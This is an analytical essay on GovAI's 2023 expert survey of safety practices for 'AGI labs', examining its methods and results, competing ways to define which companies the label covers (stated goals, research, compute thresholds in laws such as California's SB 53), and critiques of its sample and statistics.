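# The definition of "AGI labs" in GovAI's 2023 expert survey on AGI safety practices

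## The survey and what its respondents agreed on

In May 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a survey of experts on what "AGI labs" should do to reduce the risks of their work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people, and the labs are companies such as OpenAI that are trying to build it. Fifty-one experts rated 50 statements, each describing a policy, process or organizational structure that such a lab should have, and on average they agreed with all 50.

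GovAI is a research non-profit that works mainly on the threats general-purpose AI may pose to security. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it has been independent since 2021. Seven people wrote the survey paper: Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung, David McCaffary, Lennart Heim, Emma Bluemke and Ben Garfinkel. Schuett, the lead author, holds a doctorate in law and now uses the surname Freund, as on GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page. Dreksler ran GovAI's survey research, which also covered the general public and local US policymakers, according to GovAI's *Noemi Dreksler* page. Garfinkel leads the organization.

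By the spring of 2023, AI companies had begun to talk openly about AGI, but nobody had settled how to build it safely. In February, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its mission was to make sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It also called for independent audits before new systems are released, and for public standards on when a developer should stop training a model or judge it safe to release, which implies that no such standards existed. On 8 March, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) raised the prospect of AI "equaling or exceeding human level performance at most intellectual tasks" within a decade. Anthropic was still planning at that point to make public safety commitments and to let an outside organization evaluate its models.

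Critics of the companies saw the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write "shared safety protocols". The letter quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important "at some point", and argued that this point had come.

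On 20 April, six days before the survey opened, Google DeepMind (2023) published a memo in which its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that "AI - and ultimately AGI" could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. On 4 May, while the survey was still open, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) reported that officials and executives had agreed that "more work is needed" on safeguards.

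### What the survey was for

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts to find out which safety practices already had broad support among them and which needed more work. Among other groups, the Partnership on AI had started talks on shared protocols for "large-scale AI models", and The Future Society wanted an industry code of conduct for developers of general-purpose AI. Schuett and colleagues found no independent effort aimed specifically at organizations trying to build AGI.

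They worked from a simple model of how a safety measure ends up in law:

1. Different companies experiment with different measures.
2. Best practices emerge from the experiments.
3. Standard-setting bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draw on the best practices.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

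The survey asked experts whether safety practices tried by individual companies should become standard. One such practice is dangerous capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things such as manipulate people. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, to test the model for risky behavior, including persuasion and long-horizon planning. For one company's experiment to become a best practice, people who know the field have to come to think that every comparable company should do the same, and a survey is a fairly cheap way to find out whether they do.

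Schuett and colleagues noted that the steps in this sequence often run in parallel, and hoped the results would also be useful to standard-setters and legislators. The steps already overlapped in Europe, where standards bodies were writing standards for the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal, so the third and fourth steps were under way before the second had got very far.

### How the survey worked

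The questionnaire opened by defining "AGI" as AI able to "reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks". It defined "AGI labs" as "organizations that have the stated goal of building AGI", and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. It then extended the term to companies "like Microsoft and Meta" because they "conduct similar research (e.g. training very large models)". In *New Survey*, a summary that GovAI posted on 5 June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they had told respondents the term "primarily" covered organizations with the stated goal. The questionnaire also defined a practice as an AGI lab's internal policy, process or organizational structure meant to reduce risk.

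The authors invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The response rate of 55.4% was high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. The sample was purposive, meaning that the authors chose people for their expertise rather than at random. They first chose sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society, and a catch-all category that included government, consulting firms and other technology companies), then organizations within each sector, then experts within each organization. Finally, they added individuals from outside those organizations. They judged expertise by publications and professional roles, and also considered availability. To keep the answers anonymous, they collected names in a separate questionnaire.

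The 50 statements came from four sources. Some described what individual labs already did, such as assessing risks before deployment. Others described what a lab had announced but not yet done. For example, OpenAI had said it would commission third-party model audits, in which an organization independent of the developer assesses a model. A third group came from the research literature and included reporting safety incidents and having outsiders audit a company's governance. The rest came from conversations with experts and colleagues.

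The authors deliberately kept the statements short and general. One is that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", but it doesn't specify which capabilities those are, how long the pause lasts or who decides. Another is that labs should register training runs "above a certain size" with "an appropriate state actor", but it doesn't specify the size or the actor. None of the statements includes a date. Nearly all are about what labs should do, but one is worded slightly less strongly, that labs "should strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an API (an interface that lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it).

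Respondents could rate each statement strongly disagree (-2), somewhat disagree (-1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) or strongly agree (2), or choose "I don't know", which had no score. They had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. All 51 respondents answered each required statement, and between 36 and 39 answered each optional one. Half the respondents finished in 11 minutes or less. Someone who answered all 50 statements in 11 minutes spent an average of about 13 seconds on each.

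Most of the results are reported as mean agreement and total agreement. Mean agreement is the average score on the scale from -2 to 2, excluding "I don't know" answers. Total agreement is the share of people answering an item who somewhat or strongly agreed, with "I don't know" answers included in the denominator. An item can therefore have a fairly high mean but low total agreement if many respondents answered "I don't know".

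### Results

Mean agreement across the 50 practices was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of those answering agreed with a practice, 4.6% disagreed, and about a tenth were neutral or chose "I don't know". For 28 practices, more than half of those answering chose "strongly agree". Seven practices drew no disagreement, including know-your-customer checks, in which a lab finds out who a customer is before giving access to a powerful model.

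Schuett and colleagues report two different 98% figures that are easy to confuse. More than half of the people who rated each practice agreed with it in 49 of 50 cases (98%). Separately, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed with each of the most popular practices. The first result is much weaker, because a practice with 56% support counts toward it as much as one with 98%.

The abstract lists five practices that reached 50 of 51. In the full counts from Schuett and colleagues there are seven, the other two being the monitoring of deployed systems and an internal review of possible harms before a lab publishes research. Even the missing fifty-first person differs from item to item. On dangerous capabilities evaluations that person answered "I don't know"; on third-party model audits someone somewhat disagreed, and on red teaming someone strongly disagreed. (A red team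 is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.)

The table gives the five practices with the highest mean agreement and the five with the lowest, with the core of each statement's wording.

| Practice | What AGI labs should do | Mean agreement | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | before deployment, "take extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" that powerful models pose | 1.90 | 50 of 51 (98.0%) |
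| Dangerous capabilities evaluations | "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", such as misuse potential, manipulation and power-seeking | 1.88 | 50 of 51 (98.0%) |
| Third-party model audits | "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | 1.80 | 50 of 51 (98.0%) |
| Safety restrictions | "establish appropriate safety restrictions" after deployment, for example on who can use a model and whether it can reach the internet | 1.80 | 50 of 51 (98.0%) |
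| Red teaming | "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" | 1.76 | 50 of 51 (98.0%) |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | "notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models" | 0.90 | 37 of 51 (72.5%) |
| Notify affected parties | "notify parties who will be negatively affected" by a powerful model before deploying it | 0.89 | 20 of 36 (55.6%) |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | "allow researchers from other labs to scrutinize powerful models before deployment" | 0.72 | 23 of 39 (59.0%) |
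| Avoid capabilities jumps | "not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models" | 0.64 | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| Notify other labs | "notify other labs before deploying powerful models" | 0.44 | 16 of 38 (42.1%) |

The lowest-rated statements are mostly about notifying outsiders before a release or giving them access. Respondents did support other kinds of information sharing. The statement that labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and one another had a mean of 1.72, and 49 of 51 respondents agreed with it. Sharing intelligence on security threats between labs had a mean of 1.49, and nobody disagreed. Respondents were not asked for reasons, so commercial secrecy, antitrust worries and doubt about the usefulness of advance notice could each explain why it was rated lower.

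Respondents also tended to agree more strongly with broad aims than with particular ways of achieving them. Safety restrictions on deployed models scored 1.80, but releasing a model in stages scored 1.33 and releasing it only through an API scored 1.19. Assessing risks before deployment scored 1.90, while a board risk committee scored 1.39, a chief risk officer 1.38 and an internal audit team that reports to the board 1.29. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the deployment statements were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the case. That may be so, but the statement on safety restrictions is hardly more specific, since it asks for "appropriate" restrictions, which are hard to oppose.

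Some items with middling averages divided respondents more sharply than others with similar averages. One statement said that labs should not open-source powerful models, meaning release them for anyone to download and modify, "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe". Twenty-nine of 51 respondents strongly agreed and seven disagreed, for a mean of 1.25. The item on avoiding hype had almost the same mean, 1.18, but 27 people somewhat agreed and only one disagreed. The item on capabilities jumps had the highest rate of disagreement, at 16.2%, or six of 37 respondents.

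The statement on enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, 13 out of 51 (25.5%). Enterprise risk management is a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks of every kind, and the statement gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000 as example frameworks. The authors concluded that many respondents did not know what it was, and that the survey should have described it more accessibly. The results are consistent with this explanation. Only 56.9% of all respondents agreed with the statement, but 76% of the 38 who gave a rating did. A similarly phrased statement on information security standards had a mean rating of 1.48, compared with 1.00 for this one, and about half as many "I don't know" answers.

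### A worked example: notifying other labs

Notifying other labs, the only practice without majority agreement, also shows how the two measures can differ. Thirty-eight people answered this optional item. One strongly disagreed, four somewhat disagreed, 11 neither agreed nor disagreed, 12 somewhat agreed, four strongly agreed and six did not know.

For the mean, multiply each count by its score and add up:

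(1 × -2) + (4 × -1) + (11 × 0) + (12 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 14

Thirty-two people gave a rating, so mean agreement is 14/32, or 0.44. Total agreement is the share of all 38 respondents who agreed, including the six who did not know in the denominator. Twelve plus four people agreed, so it is 16/38, or 42.1%.

The mean is positive because 16 people agreed and only five disagreed. The 11 neutral answers pull it toward zero but cannot make it negative. In total agreement, a neutral answer lowers the figure as much as a "strongly disagree" does. Excluding the six "I don't know" answers would still not produce a majority, because 16 of the remaining 32 people agreed and the authors counted a majority as more than half.

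Schuett and colleagues wondered whether respondents disliked the idea of notifying other labs or merely thought it unworkable. If the latter, they suggested, it might be more feasible than people expected, since OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had come out on the same day and this was unlikely to be chance. They conceded that it might have been chance, and a shared release date is weak evidence that either company notified the other. Their main finding about the proposed practices, that participants "on average, agreed with all of them", is true of notifying other labs only if "on average" refers to the mean score, because most of the people who answered that item did not agree with it.

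## Which organizations the label should cover

The survey's definition of an AGI lab combines a test of stated goals with a test of similar research, and an organization can pass one but fail the other. Newer laws mostly rely instead on measurable criteria, such as the computing power used to develop a model or a company's revenue. Several of the survey's statements make little sense until someone picks a test, because a lab can't notify "other labs" without knowing which organizations count.

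### Going by the stated goal

Companies usually announce what they want to build long before they can build it, so anyone who wants safeguards in place before AGI exists can start with the organizations that say they are trying to build it. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* shows how early this can work. For the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched websites, publications and databases and found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. DeepMind and OpenAI were two of the four largest. No model at the time had used even a hundredth of the training compute at which California's current law starts to apply, so a threshold at that level would have missed them both.

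An organization's stated goal also suggests how far it will go in developing AI. A company that says it wants AGI has signaled that it plans to continue past the point where a company that only wants a better search engine could stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that some companies were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous".

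The problem is that the definition also covers many other organizations. Most of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest were academic brain projects in Lausanne, included because Fitzgerald and colleagues treat brain emulation, the simulation of a biological brain on a computer, as a kind of AGI. They also found many projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it, and counted those separately. The GovAI survey's definition doesn't make this distinction. Read literally, it includes a three-person start-up whose website claims it is building AGI, so that start-up ought to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee.

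It also misses organizations that don't say they are trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly stated that aim, because including them all would have overwhelmed the rest of the data. This was a sensible way to keep the count manageable, but every company the GovAI survey gave as an example builds its models with deep learning, so a major developer could have stayed off such a list by not mentioning AGI.

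The survey lists Anthropic with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a core example of an organization with the *stated* goal of building AGI, but Anthropic is a less clear case. In a footnote to their June 2023 post, Schuett and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not use the term "AGI" in public. It talked mainly about "frontier models" or "transformative AI systems", but was "generally considered to pursue the goal of building AGI". The same footnote appears in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), a paper on internal audit teams, which check a company's risk management. Schuett cites documents for the goals of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but only gives the footnote for Anthropic, so Anthropic's inclusion rests on its reputation.

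A fairly natural way to keep Anthropic as an example is to count goals stated in other words. The AI that Anthropic foresaw in March 2023 very nearly fits the survey's definition of AGI, but Anthropic was describing what it expected, which isn't the same as stating a goal. Counting paraphrases also means someone has to judge which ones are close enough. Classing Anthropic with the other two seems right to me only if the test is what it was building rather than what it said it aimed to build.

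Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of "AGI" was vague and that no definition was generally accepted. OpenAI alone had two definitions, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" in its charter and, later, just "generally smarter than humans". Two companies with the same research program could disagree in good faith about whether they were building AGI.

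Since 2025 many companies have moved away from the term "AGI". The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025) described technology executives "jumping ship for any other term they can find". Feedbagel's digest of that article, *AI Companies Shift Away from "AGI" Terminology in Marketing and Communications*, lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies no longer pushing the term. That list includes all five of the survey's examples, if Google is counted as Google DeepMind. By August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a useful term". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About AGI* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having "always disliked" the term, and its president, Daniela Amodei, as calling it "outdated".

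AI leaders' reasons for dropping the term "AGI" are disputed. Fortune reported that some people accused them of creating confusion to avoid regulation, and its report included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics. Gizmodo noted that some in the industry present the change as a move to even more ambitious goals. Under either explanation the research continues, and a company that dropped the word would leave the survey's core category without changing anything it does.

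The retreat is also incomplete, since executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled" in 2025. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites statements of intent to build AGI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. xAI and DeepSeek launched after the survey closed, and the stated-goal test would add them without a change to the definition.

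The term "AGI" once had financial consequences too. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained an AGI clause, and in February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged. In April, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes both statements, interpreted this as the end of the clause (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

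### Going by the research

The argument for adding Microsoft and Meta is that a model can be dangerous whatever its developer's goals. Schuett wrote in the internal audit paper that "many of the same risks will emerge" if the two companies keep training very large models, regardless of their stated goals. Yet Schuett left them outside the label in that paper, and wrote only that the recommendations might also apply to them. Both GovAI papers date from May 2023, and the audit paper cites the survey as the source of its definition, but the label covers Microsoft and Meta only in the survey.

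That difference can reverse a finding. Schuett reported that, based on public information, AGI labs did not seem to have internal audit teams. A few pages later, the paper lists Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, among the big technology companies that did seem to have them. The survey counts Microsoft and Meta among its five named AGI labs, so under its definition at least two of the five already seemed to have internal audit teams.

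The research test is weak too, because "similar" needs a point of comparison. Schuett and colleagues set no size for the "very large models" they gave as an example. Still, most of the five companies named in the survey seem to qualify through this test. All five trained large models, while only OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly met the stated-goal test in the survey's own vocabulary.

Even for Microsoft and Meta, the two tests are harder to separate than they look. The 72 projects in the 2020 count included MSR AI, a Microsoft research group, and CommAI, a Facebook project. Part of a large company can pursue AGI while the rest sells office software or advertising. The survey's definition refers to "organizations" and doesn't specify whether the goal must belong to the whole company or only to a group within it.

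Schuett and colleagues wrote that most of the practices "are not inherently about AGI labs", so the findings might also be relevant to other developers of increasingly general-purpose AI. That is plainly right for many items. For example, testing a powerful model for dangerous capabilities is equally sensible whether or not the company mentions AGI.

The definition works less well for practices that depend on who belongs to the group. Sharing security information across the industry, letting researchers from other labs scrutinize a model and notifying other labs all require a list of members. Other practices, such as having a board risk committee or an internal audit team independent of senior management, depend on the organization's size. Respondents rated these statements after being given companies like OpenAI and Meta as examples. It is unclear whether they would have given the same ratings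 for a small developer, because the survey did not cover this.

### Going by models, compute or size

Anderljung and Schuett, who both worked on the survey, soon moved toward a definition based on models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper defines "frontier AI models" as highly capable foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon. It uses "could" because many safeguards have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. As a first approximation, it suggests looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power, but it notes that the definition is not precise enough for regulation.

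Later papers also used different terms for the organizations. In July 2023, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) kept the stated-goal definition but replaced "lab" with "company". It also described the survey as showing what experts thought "AGI companies" should do, although the survey's statements had said "AGI labs". By October 2024, Schuett's audit paper had been retitled *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and its definition had changed to cover organizations whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones, whatever their stated goal.

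The newer definition covers Anthropic without needing a footnote, and it covers Microsoft and Meta if their models are good enough. It excludes a start-up that only advertises grand ambitions. It also excludes an organization that is openly pursuing AGI but has yet to train an impressive model, so it loses the early warning that the old definition provided. Because the newer definition is relative, a developer that stands still while others advance eventually stops being a frontier AI developer, even though its model is as dangerous as before.

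Legislators have generally preferred fixed numbers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's systemic-risk class, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the line ten times higher. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, builds up its categories in stages:

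- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

None of this depends on what a company says about AGI. By August 2026, three US states had laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The laws do not all have the same scope. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they had converged on how to govern frontier AI but diverged on what to govern.

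Numerical criteria are attractive because a company can't easily dispute whether it meets them. Training a very large model also takes resources that are hard to hide, and Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can track those resources to see which companies are scaling up. But Caputo mainly argues that this tracking worked best while progress came from pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training, and that this period may be ending.

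Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the same objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also improve when they are given more computing power to reason with after training, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

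A threshold based on computing power also requires rules for what to count. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and they restart failed training runs from an earlier point. A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a model below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a law could settle each of these cases, but that states would settle them differently and companies would have reason to stay just under the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise warns that leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches of development would let developers manipulate the total. SB 53 addresses part of the problem by including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't mention computing power used to generate data.

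SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the three definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether it is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A definition based on a company's stated goal does fairly well on all three criteria. Anyone can look up what a company has said, whereas outsiders often don't know how much computing power went into a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, could not say whether o1 had crossed 10^26 operations. The problem with using a stated goal is that a company can easily change it.

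Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, as US law often does with banks and insurers. Companies change more slowly than models, and many of the risks come from how a company operates, such as how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the past year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research into AI models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing typical human cognition across many kinds of task.

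This is very close to the survey's definition of an AGI lab. "Express" covers organizations that say they aim to build AGI, and "foreseeable" covers those that avoid the term or, like Microsoft and Meta in 2023, do the same kind of work. The spending floor excludes start-ups. Because it is based on research spending, it also closes a gap in SB 53, under which a company with billions from investors but no sales would not count as a *large* frontier developer, no matter how much training it did. Courts would still have to decide what aim is "foreseeable", but they could consider what a company builds and buys as well as what it says.

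A company might try to stay below the floor by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They concede that they have no "very good answer" to dangerous capabilities spreading to cheaper models from smaller developers. California's legislators knowingly left the same gap in SB 53, which states that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

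### "Lab" or "company"

Another objection is to the word "labs". In *Stop calling them labs*, a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sawyer (2025) argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may once have been mainly research laboratories but had become technology companies. Sawyer wrote that laboratories don't sell software to hundreds of millions of people or hire large numbers of lobbyists, and that calling these companies labs makes them sound like harmless groups extending human knowledge. The writer Robin Sloan made the same case in August 2026 in *You don't have to tell them "labs"*, noting that a business hiring "Growth Account Executives" is a company (Sloan, 2026). Sloan allowed that SSI, a secretive start-up, might really be a lab.

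Several commenters on *Stop calling them labs* replied that "AI company" is too broad. One pointed out that it includes Palantir, a data-analysis firm that markets itself as an AI company. Werner observed that it also includes a business selling a thin layer of software on top of ChatGPT. "Lab" at least conveys that major research happens there. Someone else thought "lab" might even help people worried about safety, since it calls to mind mad scientists and things that escape.

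sawyer accepted that the companies need a name of their own and suggested "frontier AI companies", which meets most of these objections. It also fits the survey's membership better than "AGI labs" did. As an example of how odd the word "lab" is, sawyer wrote that nobody, to sawyer's knowledge, had ever called Facebook one. GovAI's survey had done almost exactly that two years earlier, when it put Facebook's parent company, Meta, among the AGI labs.

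## What the agreement shows

The definition of an AGI lab matters mainly because the experts agreed so widely on what AGI labs should do. Schuett and colleagues interpreted the results as a consensus among leading experts for "an entire portfolio" of safeguards. They argued that the field of AGI safety and governance is small and that the 92 people they invited include many of its leading figures. The 51 who responded supported nearly every practice on the list and, when asked what was missing, suggested 50 more.

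The authors suspected that more exact statements would have drawn less agreement than their abstract ones. They still called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because the aim was to find out which general practices have support before working out the details. This is a reasonable way to start. If they had asked about one particular audit scheme, some people who want audits but dislike that scheme would have disagreed, and their answers would have looked the same as those of people who oppose all audits. But the plan only works if support for the general idea survives once the details are filled in, and the survey provides little evidence on that.

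The Unjournal, which publishes commissioned evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation, report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy. The evaluators were less sure about what the authors inferred from the answers.

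### Whom the authors asked

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), Evaluator 1's main worry about the sample was "over-representation of safety-minded respondents". Reinstein and Pacchiardi's forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), quotes the evaluator's evidence for this, that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs.

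Twenty-five of the 51 respondents, or 49%, chose "AGI lab" as their sector. Respondents could choose more than one sector, and Schuett and colleagues divided 25 by the 57 selections instead of by the 51 people, so their figure of 43.9% is too low.

Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven were at Google DeepMind, one was at Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The 18 unnamed respondents may include people from those companies. If all 11 from Google DeepMind chose "AGI lab", that company supplied at least 44% of the lab respondents. One of the 11 was Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and another named respondent, Robert Trager, listed GovAI as his affiliation. Nobody reported working in government, although Evaluator 1 described the paper as finding support "across AGI labs, governments, and civil society".

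The large number of lab employees is evidence that the sample was safety-minded, even though the labs would bear the costs of safety practices. The authors chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so at a lab they would mostly have reached staff who work on those subjects. Two of the Google DeepMind respondents, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, had recently written about the strategy of the company's alignment team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their views may differ a lot from those of the executives who decide when a product ships.

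The large share of lab respondents can't explain the agreement on the most popular practices. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with each one, so at least 25 of the 26 non-lab respondents agreed.

Even if all 41 people who didn't answer had refused to endorse anything, 16 of the 50 practices would still have had the support of more than half of the 92 people invited. At least 47 respondents agreed with each of those 16.

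The list of 92 experts is a bigger problem. The researchers admitted that choosing leading experts was subjective and that they probably favored people they knew. They suggested that later surveys include less senior people and experts from other fields, such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. A wider sample wouldn't necessarily have agreed less, since a nuclear safety engineer might support risk assessments even more strongly than an AI researcher does.

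AI researchers who doubt that AGI poses a serious risk might see no reason for a company to register its training runs with a government. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about their beliefs on catastrophic risk and noted that research on the subject "is often met with skepticism, even by experts". The GovAI survey is therefore fairly good evidence of what specialists in AGI safety and governance thought in the spring of 2023, but much weaker evidence of what AI experts in general thought.

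### What they asked

Evaluator 2, quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi, raised a different kind of selection bias. Some of the survey's statements came from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab staff may simply have been endorsing their own employers' practices.

The highest-rated items fit this suspicion. By May 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all using red teams and working on dangerous capabilities evaluations, and OpenAI had announced third-party audits. Board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which the authors could not find at the labs, scored clearly lower.

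But people outside the labs supported the labs' existing and planned practices just as much. Third-party model audits had a mean score of 1.80 among lab staff and 1.82 among both academics and civil society respondents (those at think tanks and nonprofits). Several practices scored well even though the authors found no public information on whether labs followed them. Evaluating models again after deployment scored 1.73, and emergency response plans and risk assessments before training each scored 1.65. Familiarity may have raised some practices' scores, but loyalty to an employer doesn't explain the pattern. Evaluator 2 suggested explicit criteria for including or excluding statements, which would have made the problem easier to assess.

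The lack of trade-offs is a more serious problem. Evaluator 1 wrote that the items "mostly capture agreement in principle", and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits that significantly delayed a product. Hardly any of the statements mention a drawback. Two statements about publishing the results of risk assessments and outside scrutiny do, but they exempt anything that would "unduly reveal proprietary information", so respondents didn't have to weigh openness against commercial secrecy. Respondents also didn't have to rank the practices or choose among them, so someone who thought a lab could carry out only ten of the 50 could still agree with all of them.

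The experts were well aware of the costs. On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the authors held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 attended. Schuett and colleagues asked them what was holding back best practices, and the answers included:

- Labs might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same.
- A lab might race ahead for fear that a less responsible developer would get there first.
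- Cooperation between labs might break antitrust law.
- Someone suing a lab might use its own risk disclosures as evidence.

Any of these could lead someone who strongly agreed with a practice to oppose it at their own company a month later. The questionnaire didn't cover them.

"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance" acknowledges most of these gaps, along with the missing reasons and dates. It notes that some respondents may have taken a statement to mean "now" and others "as we approach AGI". For example, one statement said a lab's information security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. Two people could strongly agree with it and still disagree about whether any lab should start paying for that security this decade. The paper concludes that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice are "still very much up for debate".

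More detail wouldn't always have reduced support. The statement on registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" scored only 1.06, and the authors guessed that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate. Naming one might have won over some respondents and put off others. A score on a vague statement, high or low, doesn't reliably predict how much support a specific rule would get.

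Evaluator 2 also thought the conclusion that labs "need to improve their risk management practices" might be true, but found it hard to see how it followed from the results. The ratings alone can't support it, since they measure what experts want and not what labs do. But the authors also searched public information and found no sign of the three risk-management structures at the labs. Together, the ratings and the search suggest that labs fall short of what experts want. Experts were no more enthusiastic about these structures than about the average practice on the list, though, so the survey is a weak basis for making them a priority.

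### Whether lab staff agreed more

Schuett and colleagues reported that lab staff agreed significantly more than the other two groups, but the statistics behind this finding don't hold up. The overall mean was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The researchers took this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly, which would be encouraging if true, since these are the people who would have to follow them.

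The authors used a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups as follows:

1. Form every possible pair that has one member from each group.
2. Count the pairs in which the first group's member has the higher score, and count each tie as half.
3. Call the total U. If the groups don't differ, U should be about half the number of pairs.

With 25 lab respondents and 13 academics, there are 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U can't be more than 325 if each person counts once. The paper reports a U of 325,295, so the test must have compared individual ratings, counting each person's answers to as many as 50 statements as separate observations.

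The test assumes that ratings are independent, but someone who strongly agrees with one safety practice is likely to agree with the next. Fifty ratings from one person therefore contain much less information than one rating from each of 50 people. Treating them as equivalent makes the sample look far larger than it is. This can make even a small difference look statistically significant, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 means very little.

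The comparison with civil society has another problem, because its reported U of 1,106,715 is too large for groups of this size. Even with ratings pooled, 25 lab respondents could have given at most 1,250 ratings and 13 civil society respondents at most 650. That makes 812,500 pairs, and U cannot exceed the number of pairs. There must be an error in either the calculation or the reporting.

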